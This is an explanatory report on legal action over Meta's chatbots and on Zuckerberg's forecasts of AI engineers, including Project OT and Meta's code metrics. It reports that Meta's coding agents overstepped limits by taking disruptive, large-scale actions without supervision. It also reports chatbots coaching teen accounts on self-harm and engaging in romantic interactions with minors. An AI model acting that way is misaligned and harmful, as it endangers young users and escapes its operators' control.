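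The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened a study of companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to minors, approve characters, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The commission can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its studies can take years, and one on the data practices of social media companies took nearly four. The commission does not appear to have published a report from the chatbot study yet.

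### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico is the only place where a court has ordered Meta to change what its chatbots do, but neither of the two large sums in the case was a penalty for chatbots. The jury reached $375 million by multiplying 75,000 violations by the maximum of $5,000 each. It had counted under-18s who used the platforms without being properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered a further $567 million to address a public nuisance, the legal term for a harm to the community at large. Of that, $420 million is for treating young people, and most of the rest is for screening and prevention.

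In a separate part of the same ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in the state. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. This requirement for adults covers characters that pose as schoolgirls.

Biedscheid reasoned that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its age checks and safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He found that mischievous and harmful use was foreseeable and even to be expected. That finding largely answers Meta's complaint about the Journal's tests.

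The order covers Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, which Biedscheid left out because it does not recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reasoning makes sense for protecting teenagers from predators but much less for chatbots, since Meta AI is also built into WhatsApp. The ban also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid believed that federal privacy law for children under 13 prevented him from imposing strict age checks, so he adopted Meta's own proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Those proposals do require Meta to treat a user it believes to be a minor as one until the user proves otherwise.

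Attorney General Raúl Torrez named the limits on chatbots as one of the most important parts of the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), but they were a small part of the case. His department's summary of the court's reforms, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026), lists ten and omits the one on chatbots.

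Meta said it would appeal. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. The orders run for five years, but this period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) pointed out that the safeguards protect only children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

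### The national settlement

Three weeks later, Meta settled with more than 50 other attorneys general, eight days into a federal trial in California over whether it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years. Meta owes about $5.3 billion of that only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day across the two apps unless a parent lets them lift the limit, and are blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts and strengthen its age checks. The judge approved the deal within a day or so.

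The terms Meta announced do not cover chatbots. Torrez, whose state was not part of the deal, told Gioino for *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026) that he had hoped the deal would match New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", but he still called it real progress.

The settlement may affect chatbots indirectly. Meta agreed to get better at finding teenagers who gave an adult birth date and moving them to the teen version of its apps, which should subject more of them to whatever chatbot limits apply there. The time limits may have less effect on chatbot use because they exempt direct messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with family and friends, and Meta's chatbots appear in the same inbox.

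On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media, as Whitford and Miller (2026) reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*. Torrez was already drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to chatbots.

### What Meta changed

Meta made its first changes within about two weeks of the Reuters report. On 29 August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations. It also limited teenagers to a small group of AI characters meant for education and creativity, and called all these measures interim. In late September Business Insider published newer guidelines for the contractors who train the chatbots. These reversed, on paper, the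 most notorious passage of the content risk standards by prohibiting romantic role-play when the user is a minor or asks the bot to play one.

In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls planned for 2026. Parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics their children discussed with AI. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, so the controls fell short of what safety staff had wanted.

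On 23 January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters everywhere until it had a new version with parental controls. The announcement came ten days before the New Mexico trial. The suspension applied to users registered as teenagers and to those Meta suspected were teenagers based on its age-prediction system. It met only part of Markey's request for a halt to all of Meta's chatbots for minors, because Meta AI stayed available to teenagers with age-based protections.

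Meta added self-harm alerts in July 2026 and wider supervision tools in October. Supervision does little for teenagers whose parents never set it up, and those parents may be the least likely to know what their children say to a chatbot. The advocacy group Fairplay similarly told Gioino that the August settlement was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". Suspending the characters did restrict a feature, and protected teenagers whether or not their parents were paying attention, as long as Meta had their ages right.

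There is little independent evidence on whether the changes work. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in August 2025 that Meta AI would coach users of accounts registered to teenagers on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It ran the tests after Meta introduced the teen version of the assistant that spring but before the interim limits, so the results apply only to the earlier safeguards. No comparable outside test of the later ones seems to have appeared. Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit, but he was describing its platforms as a whole. His order requires Meta to report on its own compliance twice a year. The national settlement provides for an independent auditor to check whether Meta keeps to its terms, but those terms do not mention chatbots.

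## The forecast that AI would work as a mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg's other big prediction of 2025 was that AI would work as a mid-level engineer at Meta. He gave dates, so it is easier to check than his case for AI friends, although Meta has not published the figure that would help most.

### What he told Rogan

In January 2025, the podcaster Joe Rogan described the fear that AI would make people obsolete and mentioned that it was already learning to code. Zuckerberg replied that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would "have an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). A mid-level engineer is one or two grades above a new graduate and completes well-defined projects without close supervision. In Speak's machine transcript, *#2255*, Zuckerberg goes on to say that the system would be "really expensive to run" at first and then become more efficient.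 Over time, he says, "AI engineers instead of people engineers" would build much of the code in Meta's apps, including the code for its AI.

Zuckerberg gave a date only for the first step, not for AI taking over much of the coding, and he immediately added that he thought it would "augment the people working on it". ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development* (2025) combined the steps and reported that Meta could begin replacing software engineers as early as 2025, which he had not said. Still, the inference was understandable, because a company that can run an AI mid-level engineer cheaply has an obvious reason to employ fewer human ones.

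When Rogan asked about jobs, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know, but guessed that AI would create more creative jobs. He cited farming, which once occupied most people and now occupies about 2%, leaving the rest free for other jobs, culture and leisure. He expected people to need ever fewer hours of work to get by, and those who love their work to accomplish far more. He allowed that "maybe this time" would be different, but said people had feared obsolescence at every earlier step.

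The farming comparison is a reasonable guide to whether an economy finds new work over several generations, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to a particular programmer. By Zuckerberg's own rough dating, the move off the land took a century or more, while he had just forecast that AI would work as a mid-level engineer by the end of 2025.

### A narrower forecast in April

In the interview with Patel where he argued for AI friends, Zuckerberg said Meta was building a coding agent and an agent for AI research, both meant to advance work on its Llama models. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal and then writes, runs, tests and corrects code. He made a second forecast, guessing that within 12 to 18 months AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts", and said he did not mean autocomplete.

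"These efforts" most naturally refers to Meta's AI research, a small part of what its engineers do. Patel titled the interview "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months", which leaves out that restriction.

In January Zuckerberg predicted what AI would be able to do, and in April he predicted what share of code it would write. The later deadline in the April forecast, some time between April and October 2026 rather than the end of 2025, is therefore not necessarily a retreat. An AI might be able to do an engineer's work and still write little of a company's code because it costs too much, it lacks access to internal systems or people don't trust it. AI could also write nearly all the code while people decide what to build, break up the work and catch the mistakes.

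There is some basis, however, for the charge that Zuckerberg changed his forecast's terms. He also told Patel that he had in mind an agent that writes better code than "the average very good person on the team". That is a higher standard than a mid-level engineer, and he gave a later date for it. He never said the January forecast had slipped, and the simplest reading is that he expected AI to have the ability first and to be widely used some months later.

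### Why he did not expect a sudden leap

Patel had raised coding because of a theory popular in other AI labs. If AI can fully automate software engineering and AI research, a company could run millions of copies of its best researcher and compress years of progress into weeks or months. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion, or a fast takeoff.

Zuckerberg found the argument "pretty compelling" and said it was one reason for Meta's coding work, but he doubted the predicted speed. "Solve one bottleneck, you get another bottleneck," he said. A one-gigawatt data centre needs a building, permits, a power supply, networking and reliable chips, and more intelligence does not speed up permits much. People also need time to learn how to use AI systems, and the systems need time to learn what people want.

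His example was a Meta team that had tried some years earlier to automate experiments on ad ranking, the process that decides which ads each person sees. The system was meant to study the company's past experiments and propose new ones. The team found that its engineers already had more good ideas than it could test. Each test used computing power and needed hundreds of thousands or millions of users to give a statistically reliable result, so even 3.5 billion users were not enough to test every idea.

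A hypothetical example shows why extra ideas were worth so little. Suppose a team has 300 ideas and can run 100 tests a month. It tests the best 100, which earn $10,000 each on average, or $1 million in all. The weakest 20 of these earn $6,000 each, and the next best 100 would have earned $5,000 each. An AI then contributes 1,000 ideas worth $4,000 each. The team has more than four times as many ideas but earns nothing extra, because the new ones are all worth less than those it already tests. If 20 of the AI's ideas were worth $12,000 each, they would replace the weakest 20 and add $120,000 a month. Doubling the number of tests without any AI would add $500,000 a month.

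Zuckerberg's standard was stricter than this arithmetic implies. He said the AI's *average* idea would have to beat everything the team was already testing before the AI became even marginally useful. That is too strict if engineers can spot the 20 good ideas in advance, but the average does matter if they have to choose among the AI's ideas more or less blindly.

The example also left out the labour of running experiments, which Meta later reported reducing. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes engineers designing experiments, launching training runs, looking for bugs and analysing results, in cycles that last days to weeks. It calls this manual process "a bottleneck to innovation", nearly the opposite of what Zuckerberg had told Patel. The agent handles the whole cycle. According to daily.dev's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)*, it let three engineers deliver improvements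 to eight models, work that had previously taken two engineers per model, or 16 people. An agent that saves this much labour can be valuable even if its ideas are no better than the engineers'.

His broader point about bottlenecks has held up better. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". It is less certain how far the advertising case applies to AI research. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, but they can test many changes to a model without recruiting a million users.

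### What Meta has disclosed about its own code

The first useful figures came four weeks after the January forecast's deadline. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025. Most of the growth came from coding agents, with a big jump in the last quarter. Output from "power users" of the tools rose 80% in a year. Zuckerberg said individual, very talented people were starting to finish projects that had once needed big teams.

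A rise of 30% is large for one year, and because much of it came late, the rate at the end of December was probably higher than the year's average. But Li did not define output, and the power users may have been unusually productive to begin with. The figures fit a tool that makes engineers considerably faster, but a competent colleague for each engineer would probably have raised output more. On the same call Zuckerberg said 2026 would be the year AI "starts to dramatically change the way that we work", a year later than many people had understood him to mean in January.

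The share of code that AI writes is the number that matters for the April forecast, but Meta does not seem to have published it. Only targets have leaked. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported in April 2026 that some engineers were supposed to write 50% to 80% of their code using AI. Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles* described a goal for the first half of 2026 that 65% of engineers would use AI to write more than 75% of the code they commit to the shared repository.

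Just under half of the code would have been written with AI if Meta had met that second target exactly, every engineer had written the same amount, and the other 35% had not used AI at all. The real share would presumably have been higher, since the others would have used it somewhat. But code written "with AI" can include work that a person mostly wrote. Meta also tied performance reviews to the use of AI, which gives employees a reason to use it whether or not it helps.

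The Information reported that Meta, trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, asked thousands of engineers to make at least one code change a week with its in-house agent, MetaCode. They were to correct the model's mistakes and submit the corrections for Meta to use in training. One change a week is a modest request if AI was already writing most of the code. But engineers may have been doing most of their work with other companies' models, and Li listed payments for outside AI among the reasons Meta's costs rose in the second quarter of 2026.

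Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta was not trying to build a general developer tool. By July 2026 he was telling investors that Meta's internal coding tools could serve other businesses, and Meta released Muse Code in August. The release shows that Meta saw a market for its coding technology, but it does not show how much of an engineer's job the technology can do.

The 18 months in the April forecast ran out at the end of October 2026. The forecast may well have come true, given how hard Meta pushed its engineers and how much progress other laboratories had made by then, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

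### Project OT

Meta's plans for 2026 assumed much more than a 30% gain. Katie Paul's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation published on 26 August, describes a plan that Zuckerberg and his top executives devised at his Hawaii compound in January. Under Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups would supervise it. Two people familiar with the project told Paul that executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. One human-resources executive expected cuts at least as large as those made three years earlier, which were about 25%. Job losses and transfers would come in two waves, in May and November.

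An internal playbook set out the new structure, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five, and engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. Meta went ahead with the first wave the next day, cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026), an Engadget article, summarized the affair as "the AI wasn't good enough". That may be right, but Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, and he had other reasons to hesitate. Employees were in open revolt. Many believed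 they were training their replacements, because Meta had assigned engineers to write puzzles for training data and had installed software that recorded US staff's keystrokes and mouse clicks. Some investors were also asking what Meta's AI spending had achieved.

Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure, but said the figure came from scenarios for certain teams, that the exercise excluded several major units, and that it never planned to cut 60% of the company. It said leaders had cancelled the second wave before deciding how many people would go. "Ultimately, we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," its statement said. This fairly corrects anyone who took 60% as a company-wide plan, but the main finding stands, because a company does not model teams at 40% of their size unless it thinks something else might do the work.

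The most informative part of the investigation is a set of four internal figures on year-over-year changes. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the first two to a June post by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and the rest to other internal posts. Meta declined to comment on the data.

| What Meta counted | Change on the year before |
|---|---|
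| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | up 220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | up 36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | up 40% |
| Time employees spent fixing those incidents | up 70% |

The figures don't fully support The Next Web's conclusion that the agents were producing "volume rather than value", or Cornelißen's that most of the extra code got stuck somewhere on its way to users. The first two rows count different things. Much work on internal platforms is never meant to become a feature, and an agent that splits one job into three small changes triples the count without doing any more work. The figures also don't separate code by agents from code by people, or show what would have happened without AI. Meta's workforce had grown by only 6% during 2025, so a 36% rise in features would be impressive if AI caused it. But that is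 less than the 220% might have led executives to expect, and it comes nowhere near justifying a team 60% smaller.

Incidents rose much less than code changes, so there were fewer per change, but they rose slightly faster than features. The time spent on each incident rose by about a fifth (1.7 divided by 1.4), which could mean that failures had become harder to understand. Without the underlying totals, one can't tell whether the extra repair work cancelled out much of the gain.

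Better evidence that agents caused some of the trouble comes from the posts themselves. Infrastructure teams reported warning signs in March, and a post in April said unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Working without close supervision is what distinguishes a mid-level engineer from a junior one, and on this evidence some of Meta's agents were not ready for it in spring 2026. (Press accounts also mention that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to get into prominent Instagram accounts in June. That was a customer-service product, and has little bearing on whether AI can program.)

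Zuckerberg conceded part of this at a staff meeting in July, saying that the "trajectory of the agentic development" over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He was disappointed with the pace but still expected benefits within three to six months. Later that month he told investors that AI was helping teams ship faster and named three new apps, Instants, Forum and Seller. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* pointed out that the company did not quantify the gain. In October Meta (2026) quoted him as seeing "velocity across the board", again without giving a figure.

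The May layoffs do not show what AI does to programmers' jobs either. Meta described Project OT as partly an effort to cut costs, at a time when it expected to spend at least $130 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026 and had only $784 million of free cash flow in the second quarter. It was still hiring expensive AI specialists. Zuckerberg has promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. In an essay that summer he again predicted plentiful jobs, as he had to Rogan, but added that "company sizes may shrink".

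### How other laboratories compare

Zuckerberg's January forecast covered "the other companies" as well as Meta, and some of them have published better figures. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. If anything, "most of the code" was a cautious forecast of what a leading laboratory could do in the 17 months between the Patel interview and September 2026.

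OpenAI's figures are closer to a test of ability. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Those tasks come from a frontier laboratory, and a human mid-level engineer would fail some of them too. But an engineer who finished fewer than half of their half-day tasks would need a lot of supervision, and in March, three months after Zuckerberg's deadline, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than a quarter. If a "mid-level engineer" is someone who can complete a project independently, his forecast was too early, probably by a year or more. He did hedge with "effectively" and "a sort of", and he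 specified an engineer "that can write code". His forecast was close to right for the part of the job that consists of writing code to someone else's instructions.
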